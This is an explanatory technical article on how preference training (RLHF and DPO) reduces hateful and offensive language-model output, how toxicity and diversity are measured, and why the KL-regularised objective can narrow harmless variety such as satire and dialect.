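# Training language models on human preferences to avoid hateful and offensive text, and the effect on the diversity of what they write

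## How preference training works, and how offensiveness and diversity are measured

A large language model estimates how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. Developers first train a base model to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Most then train it further on judgements, usually by people, that one reply is better than another. This preference training is partly meant to stop the model from writing hateful and offensive text, but it also tends to make the model's replies more alike in wording, content, viewpoint and dialect. It is easier to show that preference training reduces offensive text, or that it makes replies more alike, than to show how much of the sameness comes from suppressing harm and how much from the rest of the training.

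A base model produces slurs and insults because its training text contains them. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran an automatic classifier over two collections of web pages. It rated 2.1% of the documents in one collection as probably toxic, and 4.3% in the other, which OpenAI had used to train GPT-2. At least 40,000 of GPT-2's training documents had also circulated on a Reddit forum that Reddit later quarantined. The toxic shares are small, but the prediction objective does nothing to make an insult less probable where it is a likely continuation. The researchers also gave five base models the first halves of sentences. Between 44% and 60% of the halves that the classifier had rated non-toxic led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. Some of the worst openings looked harmless, and their only warning sign was an opening quotation mark or the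 words "full of".

### Hateful, offensive, or only a mention

Hateful text attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a race, a religion or a sexual orientation. Offensive text is rude or shocking, whether or not it targets anyone. Text can be one without the other. A courteous paragraph arguing that an ethnic minority should lose the vote is hateful even though it contains no rude words. Swearing about a late bus is offensive but doesn't attack a group. Much text only mentions a group, or quotes a slur to report or object to it, which does not in itself make the text hateful or offensive.

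Researchers too often blur these categories. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, the best-known toxicity classifier. They describe researchers repeatedly asking a question about hate speech, answering it with a score for general rudeness, and not acknowledging the difference. The difference matters here because many people who want a model to write no racial abuse would still want it to be able to swear.

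### The training, step by step

The standard recipe comes from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail. The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors, whom OpenAI had screened partly for their ability to spot harmful text, wrote good replies to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.

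Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine replies from the model, which yields 6 to 36 pairs of a better and a worse reply. The instructions covered biased and toxic language, although during training OpenAI put helpfulness to the user ahead of harmlessness where the two conflicted. Contractors also ticked boxes for particular faults, such as "Denigrates a protected class". But the next stage of training uses only the ranking, so its data don't record whether a reply lost because it was bigoted, long-winded, or just not to the contractor's taste.

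The pairs serve to fit a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a single number r. Its loss on each pair is

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred reply scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong. Behind it stands an assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, that the gap between two scores fixes the odds that a person will choose one reply over the other. People are less tidy than that. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and a single contractor judged most pairs, so a fair number would have gone the other way on another day's shift.

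The last step is reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more probable. Without a constraint, this process would favor replies that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, so the objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model's probabilities. The penalty is the KL divergence (the average logarithm of the ratio between a reply's new and old probability) times a weight β, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty also keeps the model from settling on a single high-reward answer. Developers therefore knew early on that this training could reduce diversity, and they intended the KL penalty to counter that.

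In an invented example, a user asks for a one-line comment on a football team's heavy defeat, and the model has only three possible replies: an analysis ("They left the middle wide open"), an insult ("Those idiots had it coming") and a joke ("My gran would have saved two of those"). A labeller sees the analysis and the insult and prefers the analysis. The reward model initially scores them equally, so the predicted probability of that preference is σ(0) = 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Fitting moves the scores apart, say to +1 for the analysis and −1 for the insult. This gap of 2 raises the predicted probability to 88% and lowers the loss to 0.13. No labeller saw the joke, so the reward model extrapolates its score, say to 0.

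Reinforcement learning turns these scores into probabilities. If it reaches the optimum of its objective, each reply's starting probability is multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results rescaled to add up to one:

| Reply | Reward | Starting model | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | +1 | 30% | 62% | 83% |
| Insult | −1 | 30% | 8% | 1.5% |
| Joke | 0 | 40% | 30% | 15% |

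The insult has almost disappeared, as the labeller would want. In the last column, the joke has also lost more than half its share, although nobody complained about it, because it scored lower than the analysis.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims for the same optimal model without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula linking rewards to the best model's probabilities can be inverted, so that the reward can be calculated from the language model itself. The reward is β times the logarithm of a reply's new probability over its old one, plus a term that is the same for every reply to the prompt and cancels in any comparison. DPO puts this quantity in place of r in the loss above. Each training step then raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model still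 has in the wrong order. In the football example, a model with the β = 1 probabilities has a DPO loss of 0.13, the same as the reward model's. The joke does not enter the loss, so its probability after training depends on how the network generalises from the pair it was trained on.

Developers now combine these components freely. Some replace the contractors with another model that applies a written rubric. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines Olmo 3, an open model family trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check of the answer replaces human preference.

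### Measuring offensiveness

Most of the numbers in this literature are based on RealToxicityPrompts, a test set built by Gehman and colleagues. They took 100,000 sentences from web text, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each in half. A model continues the first half 25 times, for up to 20 tokens. Papers usually report the highest toxicity score among the 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Both measure worst cases more than typical behaviour. If every try carried the same risk, a 50% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would mean a risk of under 3% per try. The prompts also over-represent toxicity by design, and few people write to an assistant in half-sentences. The test is therefore much better for comparing models than for estimating how much toxic text users will see.

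The scores come from Perspective API, a free classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It gives each comment a number between 0 and 1 for how likely readers are to find it "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable". Gehman and colleagues treat that number as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann and colleagues object that the calibration used an artificial dataset that was half toxic and half harmless. Their objection seems right, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of texts with that score in any real collection are toxic.

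The classifier's errors are systematic. It scores only the first 501 characters of a text, without information about the speaker, target or conversation. Hartmann and colleagues collect evidence that it flags arguments against hate, reclaimed slurs and sentences like "I am a gay man", flags African American English too often, and misses hatred that relies on background knowledge. Jigsaw also retrained it without announcing versions. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in 2023, about 10,000 prompts had moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, a net fall of 49% in toxic prompts. Rescoring also reordered a public ranking of 37 models. A drop in measured toxicity between two papers from different years may therefore come entirely from changes in the classifier.

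Developers have also used Perspective to filter training text, and researchers have used it to label data for less toxic models. Both have then graded the models with it too, so a model that has learned the classifier's blind spots will get low toxicity scores even when its text is offensive. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the service's last day, after which nobody will be able to repeat the older measurements.

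Human raters can consider context that a classifier cannot. Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own judgements and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents but only 80% on 100 texts from GPT-2, which suggests that the classifier is less reliable on text written by language models. Human rating is slow and expensive, however, so samples are small. Ouyang and colleagues collected human toxicity ratings on 1,729 prompts, compared with 100,000 in the full test set. They had earlier dropped a label for "potentially harmful" replies because it required too much guesswork about how someone would use the text. Rarity is another obstacle, because replies to real prompts from OpenAI's customers denigrated a protected group too rarely to show any statistically significant difference between models.

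### Measuring diversity

Suppose someone asks a model four times whether a town should close its main street to cars, and gets these replies:

- Yes. Shops do better when people walk.
- Yes. Walkers spend more in local stores.
- No. Shops do worse when people walk.
- Let the residents vote on it first.

The oldest approach divides the number of distinct word sequences by the total number. For two-word sequences, this gives 21 out of 24, or 0.875. The two yes replies make the same point, but as a pair they score 1, the maximum, because they share no two-word sequence. The "Shops do better" and "Shops do worse" replies contradict each other but score only 0.75. The score reflects only wording, so it can be reported as diversity of wording but not of ideas.

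To measure differences in meaning, researchers use sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the average distance between all pairs of replies. A good embedding will put the two yes replies close together, but it may well put the no close to them too, since all three are about shops and walking. Karouzos and colleagues therefore add a classifier that detects whether one reply contradicts another, and here the no contradicts both yeses. However, contradiction is a rough measure of variety of viewpoint. Contradictory replies may express several positions or may just be incoherent, and Karouzos and colleagues concede that they cannot tell which.

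In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) propose a measure that is easier to interpret. They arrange the similarities between all pairs of replies in a matrix, divide it by the number of replies, and take the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues. The result is the effective number of different replies. For four replies, it is 4 if they have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. If the two yeses in the street example count as the same and everything else as wholly different, the score is 2.83, slightly below three because half the replies are yeses. When the number of equally common answers doubles from four to eight, the Vendi score also doubles, while the average distance, which here is the chance that two random replies differ, rises only from 0.75 to 0.875. But the score depends on how similarity is defined. If the no counts as the same as the yeses because it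 shares their topic, the score falls from 2.83 to about 1.75.

No single measure of diversity is enough, and the most popular one, average pairwise distance, is not the best. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 embedding-based measures on how well they track the number of categories in a collection, how evenly the items spread over them, and how far apart the categories lie. Several measures beat average pairwise distance on all three. The collections had 10,000 items each, whereas Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 replies per prompt, so the ranking may not carry over to samples that small. The choice of measure can also reverse a finding. On story prompts, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 used more varied wording than its base model, scoring 0.80 against 0.23 for distinct word sequences (adjusted for length). But its stories were more alike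 in content, with an average distance between embeddings of 0.20 against the base model's 0.54.

All of this concerns diversity within one prompt, which is measured by sending a model the same request repeatedly and comparing the replies. Diversity across prompts compares replies to different requests, and it reveals habits that a model repeats whatever the request, such as a stock opening or a fixed structure. A model can have one kind of diversity without the other. It might answer each question in the same words every time, yet answer different questions differently. Or it might vary its opinions on the street closure but add an identical paragraph of caveats to each one.

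### Intended and unintended narrowing

None of these measures distinguishes a welcome loss of diversity from an unwelcome one. If a model used to answer a question about immigrants with abuse one time in five and no longer does, its answers have become less diverse by any accurate measure. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) illustrates this with a toxicity score. Driving every output's score to zero is deliberate homogenization, a "healthy mode collapse", and some homogenization of this kind is part of alignment. The concern is what Rios-Sialer calls "emergent homogenization", the unintended loss of variety that accompanies training.

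The paper's distinction is stronger than its evidence. Its experiment sampled 200 short love stories about a nurse from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, and also took the single most likely continuation. With no gender specified, about 73% of the stories had a clearly female nurse, 99% had a different-sex couple and none had a same-sex couple. This pattern is hard to defend as harm reduction, but the experiment includes no base model, so it cannot show whether preference training produced the pattern or left it in place.

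The paper argues that diversity is meaningful only once someone specifies which differences matter, and that whoever aligns a model should decide in advance which of those differences must be preserved. People will disagree about which ones. Racial abuse is an easy case, but crude humour and reclaimed slurs are harder, and a developer who labels all three toxic has decided the harder cases without discussing them.

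Once there is a list, intended narrowing can in principle be separated from unintended narrowing. In the football example, the starting model had an effective number of 2.97 replies. If training had removed only the insult and kept the balance between analysis and joke, the number would have dropped to 1.98, and all of that loss would have been intended. With β = 0.5, the effective number of harmless replies after training is 1.53, so the further drop from 1.98 to 1.53 is unintended. Finding this unintended loss in a real model requires measuring variety among the harmless replies alone, before and after training.

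## Mathematical analysis: when penalising offence also removes harmless variety

Mathematics can partly answer whether penalising hateful replies also removes harmless ones. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, an exact formula gives the best model that training could reach. The football example used this formula without proof, and it also applies to DPO, which has the same optimum. The formula shows which reward scores preserve harmless variety and which remove it.

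### Deriving the optimum

Write π(y|x) for the probability that the trained model answers prompt x with reply y, and π_base(y|x) for the same probability in the model that training starts from, which in practice has usually already gone through SFT. With r(x,y) as the reward, training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)],

where both sums run over all possible replies. The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the starting model.

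*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that without the second sum, the best model would always give the top-scoring reply to a prompt, or one of a few if some tie, because that maximises average reward. This would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

The penalty changes the optimum. Since r(x,y) equals β log exp(r(x,y)/β), the two sums merge into one:

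J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / (π_base(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β))].

The expression in the round brackets would be a probability distribution if it added up to one over all replies. Call its actual sum Z(x), and define

π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the unique optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that this kind of training is best understood as pulling a model towards a target distribution, and that one should ask what the target looks like.

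Dividing the formula for one reply, a, by the formula for another, b, removes Z(x):

π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) = [π_base(a|x) / π_base(b|x)] × exp[(r(x,a) − r(x,b)) / β].

If the two replies have the same reward, the exponential is 1 and their odds do not change. If the rewards differ, the odds change by a factor that grows exponentially with the gap. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, a gap of 0.5 by 148, and a gap of 1 by about 22,000.

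A reward that penalises only hateful text therefore does no damage to other text, at least at the optimum. Korbak and colleagues give the extreme case of a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise behave normally. Texts with curse words get probability zero, and all other texts keep their relative odds. Harmless variety shrinks when the reward gives harmless replies different scores.

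### A worked example

Suppose that 10% of the starting model's replies to a prompt are hateful, 25% are sharp satire, 25% are in a dialect and 40% are in polite standard English. Let β be 0.5, and let hateful replies lose 3 points of reward. Training multiplies their weight by exp(−3/0.5), about 0.0025, and rescales all the weights to add up to one. Now suppose that the annotators also found satire and dialect a little distasteful, so that each loses 1 point. Before rescaling, their weights are multiplied by exp(−1/0.5), about 0.135.

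| Reply type | Starting model | Only hate loses reward | Satire and dialect lose reward too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 10% | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| Sharp satire | 25% | 27.8% | 7.2% |
| Dialect | 25% | 27.8% | 7.2% |
| Polite standard English | 40% | 44.4% | 85.5% |
| Effective number of types | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

(The effective number is the exponential of the entropy of the shares.)

Hateful output is negligible whether or not satire and dialect also lose reward. A developer who checked only for hate would judge the two trained models equally successful, though the one with the extra penalties gives the same type of reply six times out of seven. Its hateful share is also slightly higher, as the last column shows, because reducing the weight of satire and dialect leaves hateful replies with a larger share of the total. Counting only the three harmless types, the effective number is 2.92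 in the starting model, still 2.92 when only hate loses reward, and 1.67 when satire and dialect lose reward as well.

Raising β alone is a poor remedy. At β = 2, dialect recovers to 21%, but hateful replies climb back to 3%, because a higher β preserves all the starting model's habits equally. The result depends on how large the penalty on hate is relative to the penalty on harmless text. If the developer raised β to 2 and also quadrupled the penalty on hate to 12 points, dialect would remain at about 22% and hateful replies would fall to 0.04%.

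The example optimistically assumes that the reward identifies hate correctly. If the reward measures rudeness instead, courteous bigotry counts as polite standard English, and its share grows along with the rest of that row.

### How a slight majority becomes near-total dominance

A 1-point penalty on satire sounds like a firm judgement, but much smaller gaps can have the same effect. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider two replies of which 51% of annotators prefer one. A reward model that fits the Bradley–Terry assumption perfectly will score the majority's reply higher by log(51/49), or 0.04. Without a KL penalty, the best model gives that reply every time. With one, training multiplies its odds by (51/49) to the power 1/β. If the starting model gives both replies equally often, the majority's reply ends up with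 these shares:

| Annotators who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the annotators' split, but only because the starting model was neutral. Had it favoured the majority's reply by 80 to 20, the trained model would give that reply 81% of the time, although the annotators are almost evenly divided. Xiao and colleagues therefore speak of an algorithmic bias, which persists even when the reward represents human preferences perfectly. They call its extreme form, in which minority preferences practically vanish, preference collapse. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, make the same point about annotation data pooled from many users. (Their β is the inverse of the one here, so a larger value means a weaker pull to the starting model.)

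Whether this amplification is a fault depends on the task. Xiao and colleagues think a model should reflect preferences in the proportions in which people hold them, and they propose replacing the KL penalty with an entropy term that would achieve this. That is a sensible goal for their example of which drink to suggest, but for a factual question one would want the better-supported answer every time. For hateful text, proportional matching would be a bad goal. If 10% of annotators preferred an insult to a civil reply, a model that matched those proportions would insult one user in ten. Amplification makes preference training good at removing abuse, but it acts just as strongly on differences of taste.

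Some information disappears even earlier, when annotators' comparisons go into a single reward model. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) proves that a single reward function must misrepresent some groups when a population has diverse preferences, and derives a lower bound on the mismatch. Suppose 60% of comparisons favour a reply in standard English and 40% favour the same content in dialect. The annotators may form two groups with firm and opposite preferences, or they may all lean slightly towards standard English. The pooled comparisons look the same in both cases, although no single score can be right for both groups in the first. The reward model learns a gap of 0.41 in favour of standard English. At β = 0.1 and with equal starting shares, the dialect reply ends up with less than 2%.

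These two problems need different solutions. More representative annotators would change the size of the majority, and perhaps which side is the majority, but training would still amplify any majority that remained. Optimising less strongly would keep more of the replies the minority prefers, but it still wouldn't be clear whom those replies suit.

### Is collapse built into the objective?

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, generalises the argument. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that under common settings the target itself is concentrated, so even perfect optimisation with unlimited computing power would produce a narrow model. Many people instead attribute lost diversity to flawed optimisation, which better algorithms or more exploration would fix. GX-Chen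 and colleagues call a target diverse only if every high-reward reply has a high probability, and they describe two ways a target can fail to meet this definition.

One is a weak KL penalty combined with unequal rewards. If two replies start out equally probable, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better one more than 10^43 times as probable as the other at β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used. A larger β can keep both replies common, but only within a narrow range that depends on the rewards and starting probabilities, which differ from prompt to prompt. In one of their simulations, two good replies have rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the lower-scoring one starts out about 6.7 times as probable as the other. At β = 0.5 it is still about four times as probable. The two are equally probable at β = 0.13, and at β = 0.01 the higher-scoring reply is ten billion times as probable.

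The other failure concerns replies with equal rewards, and here the paper's title overstates the problem. If one good reply starts out 15 times as probable as another with the same reward, it will still be 15 times as probable at the optimum, whatever β is. That target is not diverse by GX-Chen and colleagues' definition, but the training has only failed to add variety among the good replies, not removed any that was already there.

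Their experiments are also less uniform than the theory. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. In a more realistic test, they trained the chat model Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model. The average number of distinct replies barely moved, from 4.01 to 3.96 or 3.88 depending on the algorithm, which is well within the margin of error. Average distance in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19. That is a real loss, but nowhere near a collapse onto one reply. (Their remedy adjusts the rewards so that all sufficiently good replies end up equally probable.)

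### Why a nonzero probability is not enough

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) prove a result that seems to contradict the analysis above. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, they train one model to insert errors into mathematical reasoning and another to detect them. They add a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, and prove that every possible output then keeps some probability, which they present as a protection against mode collapse.

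The proof is sound. The formula for π* contains an exponential, which is never zero, so if the rewards are finite and β is above zero, any reply that the starting model could give remains possible. But its probability may be extremely small. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 in the last column of the worked example leaves dialect with a share of about 0.003%, or one reply in 35,000. All four reply types still have nonzero probability, as the proof requires, yet the effective number of types is 1.001. A user who asked for a hundred replies would almost certainly see only polite standard English.

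The guarantee also covers hateful replies, which keep a nonzero probability for the same reason. It concerns which replies a model could write, so it does not conflict with GX-Chen and colleagues, who address how probability is spread across replies.

### Training that misses its target

The formula describes the end point of ideal training, which real training may never reach. The most reassuring result so far, that penalising only hate leaves the other replies in the same proportions to one another, may therefore not hold in practice.

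Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, examine how the model changes during training. A model learns only from replies that it samples, so it reinforces common good replies more often than rare ones. Suppose two equally good replies have probabilities of 40% and 20%, and the remaining 40% is bad. Good replies earn 1 and bad ones 0, so the average reward is 0.6 and each good reply beats it by 0.4. Multiplying each good reply's probability by that advantage gives the average push it receives, which is 0.16 for the common reply and 0.08 for the rare one. The common reply therefore gains more probability and is sampled more often, which widens the gap further. Sinha and colleagues conclude that maximising expected reward leads to collapse by itself, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure. For equally good replies,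 the pressure weakens as the bad ones disappear, because the advantage shrinks towards zero. Still, the mechanism could help explain why the models in the 1-or-2 experiment settled on one number although both earned the same reward.

Researchers also disagree about what reduces variety when a model is close to the target. GX-Chen and colleagues blame the target itself, because a sufficiently flexible network can match a varied one. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame the way training approaches the target. The usual objective measures distance from the target by the reverse KL divergence, which penalises a model heavily for producing what the target excludes and only lightly for leaving out what it includes. A model that cannot match the target exactly therefore scores better by covering only part of it and avoiding what it excludes.

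Dymetman, who also worked on that paper, shows how this can happen with a reward of 1 for acceptable replies and 0 for the rest. A perfect hate filter would be a reward of this kind. As β approaches zero, the ideal optimum becomes what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the starting model with the unacceptable replies removed and all other odds intact. But a real network always leaks a little probability to unacceptable replies. In a toy example with five replies, three of them acceptable, the filtered model would give those three 20%, 44% and 36%. Consider two imperfect candidates:

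- A varied model keeps nearly those proportions but gives 7% of its probability to unacceptable replies.
- A narrow model gives 88% to a single acceptable reply and only 2% to unacceptable ones.

The narrow model has a higher average reward, 0.98 against 0.93, but also a larger KL penalty. When β is below about 0.06, the difference in reward outweighs the difference in penalty, and the narrow model scores higher on the training objective. A developer who lowers β to eliminate the last few percent of hateful replies may therefore lose harmless variety even if the reward is flawless. This is the best theoretical reason to believe suppressing harm can itself reduce variety. How often this happens depends on how badly real networks approximate the filtered model, which a five-reply example cannot show.

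Even the KL penalty may not work as the formula assumes. Training software can't compute the penalty over all possible replies, so it estimates it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares four common ways of doing so. Only one of them, which adds the estimate to the reward as the original RLHF recipe does, moves the model on average in the direction that the stated objective requires. The popular algorithm GRPO puts a different estimate directly into the loss, so it optimises something other than the stated objective. Its training was stable in the paper's tests, but there is no guarantee that it ends at π*.

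### Typicality bias

Up to this point the harmless replies lost ground because annotators disliked something about them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that variety shrinks even when annotators have nothing against any of the replies, because people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias, and they use a reply's probability under a base model as a stand-in for how typical it is. The reward then has two parts:

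r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_base(y|x),

where r_true is how good the reply really is and α is the strength of the bias. (They also allow for a noise term that is the same for all replies to a prompt and cancels out.) Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)^γ × exp(r_true(x,y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If α is zero, γ is 1 and equally good replies keep their original odds relative to each other. If α is positive, γ exceeds 1. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 makes the large ones larger relative to the small ones, so the more typical of two equally good replies becomes even more favoured.

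This calculation treats each harmless type in the worked example as a single reply and assumes that all three are equally good. Without typicality bias, satire and dialect each have a 27.8% share and polite standard English has 44.4%. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.5, γ is 2 and the share of polite standard English rises to 56%. At β = 0.1, γ is 6 and its share reaches 89%, leaving about 5% each for satire and dialect. Their shares fall even if no annotator finds them offensive, so a preference for typical wording would be enough to push out a dialect that is rare in the training text.

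To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable reply tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's. When a reply's advantage in typicality grew by one standard deviation, its odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating rose by 42% to 47%. In four other preference datasets, the preferred reply was also the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time, depending on the dataset and the base model.

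This is good evidence of a correlation between preference and probability, but it doesn't establish that people prefer a reply because it is familiar. Equally correct replies can differ in clarity, grammar and organisation, and a muddled reply is likely to be less probable and less helpful. Most of the four additional datasets lack separate correctness ratings, so for these Zhang and colleagues only counted how often the preferred reply was the more probable one, without matching on correctness. In one of the four, GPT-4 supplied the judgements instead of people.

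The estimates also can't be substituted directly into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured α using the average log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the total for the whole reply. For replies of 100 tokens, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average corresponds to 0.0057 on the total. At β = 0.1, this makes γ about 1.06, rather than the 6.7 that direct substitution would give. Long replies can differ by tens of units in total log-probability, so an exponent of 1.06 still has some effect, but a much weaker one than 6.7 would have.

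If the bias is real, collecting more comparisons will not remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a perfectly estimated reward can still carry the bias, because the bias comes from the population's judgements rather than from sampling error.

### Asking for several replies with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy requires no training. Someone who wants a joke asks the model to "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities", then picks one. In a longer version, the user asks for replies that each have a probability below 10%, which directs the model to unusual ones. The idea is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, and the most typical response to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied list rather than the very familiar joke it would give if asked for only one.

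They also offer a proof that such a list can reproduce the base model's distribution. The proof assumes that the model states accurate probabilities, so it shows only that the method could work. In one check, when asked for US states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave figures close to how often the states appear in a large collection of web text.

On poems, stories and jokes, the method raised the average distance between embeddings to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of a direct request. On the open model Tulu 3, after DPO, it retained 66.8% of the base model's diversity on this measure, against 23.8% for a direct request. Larger models gained more. People noticed the difference too, rating pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

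| Task | Direct request | Request for a list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain comes from asking for a list, and the probabilities add little. An independent test in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) suggests that this is often true. On simple questions with many right answers, GPT-4o found 93% of them within 100 answers when the prompt just asked for all answers, but 78% with Zhang and colleagues' original prompt, adapted to ask for all answers. Llama 8B showed a smaller gap, 92% against 89%. The method's success is weak evidence for the theory behind it, because a model that writes several answers in one reply can avoid repeating itself, whatever made it repetitive before.

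Either way, the gains show that a model can still have variety after preference training, even if a plain request no longer brings it out. Zhang and colleagues also ran a safety evaluation and report that the method does not sacrifice safety. That is encouraging, because if harmless variety and hateful text had disappeared for the same reason, one might expect them to return together. But the gains in variety come from poems, stories and jokes about things like octopuses. Asking for replies below 10% probability is riskier when the improbable replies to a prompt include abusive ones.

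### The missing numbers

All of these results depend on the ratio of reward gaps to β, and the size of the gaps can't be derived mathematically. If annotators prefer a standard English reply to a harmless dialect reply by 55–45, a split small enough to go unnoticed in a large set of comparisons, the reward gap is 0.2. At β = 1, this gap reduces the odds of the dialect reply against the standard English one by less than a fifth. At β = 0.1, it reduces them by a factor of more than seven. If the annotators are split 50–50, the odds don't change at either setting.

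The theory also does not establish that real models must become narrower. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some fine-tuned models are more varied than the data they should match. Researchers need annotation studies to find out whether annotators and reward models mark down satire or dialect, and measurements before and after training to find out how much variety then disappears.

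## Training experiments: how far preference training reduces offensive output

The effect of preference training on offensive output depends mostly on what the comparisons reward. Researchers who trained a small model on pairs built to differ in toxicity cut its toxicity score by more than half. Others trained larger models on about 100,000 general-purpose comparisons and found that toxicity barely changed, although the models' text became more predictable. Both results fit the formula for the optimum, in which a kind of reply becomes less likely only if it scores below the alternatives.

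### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues compared three models with 175 billion parameters: GPT-3, a version trained further with SFT only, and InstructGPT, which was trained with both SFT and RLHF. Each model continued 1,729 half-sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, once with an instruction to be respectful and once without. Perspective API and contractors rated the continuations. The prompts were spread evenly across the toxicity scale, so they were more toxic than the usual selection, which inflated the absolute scores.

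When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two models were about equally toxic. The contractors' ratings confirmed both results. When OpenAI instructed the models to be toxic, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's, according to the classifier.

The simplest explanation is that InstructGPT had become better at following instructions, whatever they were. Contractors preferred its replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time, so RLHF had greatly improved the model by their standards without making it less toxic by default. One would expect this from the training data, because OpenAI had put helpfulness first and abusive replies were rare. Few comparisons can have been between an abusive reply and a civil one, so the reward model had to extrapolate.

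The SFT model was the least toxic of the three, but contractors also liked its continuations least and thought they fitted the prompts worst. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it often wrote very short or broken text. A model can get a low toxicity score by writing almost nothing, so the score means little unless the replies are also worth reading.

RLHF did not reduce bias either. OpenAI measured bias with Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two sets of paired sentences that can show, for example, whether a model assigns a higher probability to a sentence about a man than to the same sentence about a woman. An unbiased model assigns both sentences the same probability, which yields the maximum entropy of 1 bit. Lower entropy counts as more bias, and a 90–10 split yields 0.47 bits. InstructGPT's entropy was no higher than GPT-3's, and it was lower when the model was instructed to be respectful.

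That last result may reflect narrowing more than prejudice. Entropy doesn't measure which sentence a model prefers, so a model that strongly prefers the stereotyped sentence in half the pairs and the opposite sentence in the other half scores the same as one that strongly prefers the stereotyped sentence in every pair. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in the bias and thought the instructed models were more certain of their outputs, whether or not those outputs were stereotyped.

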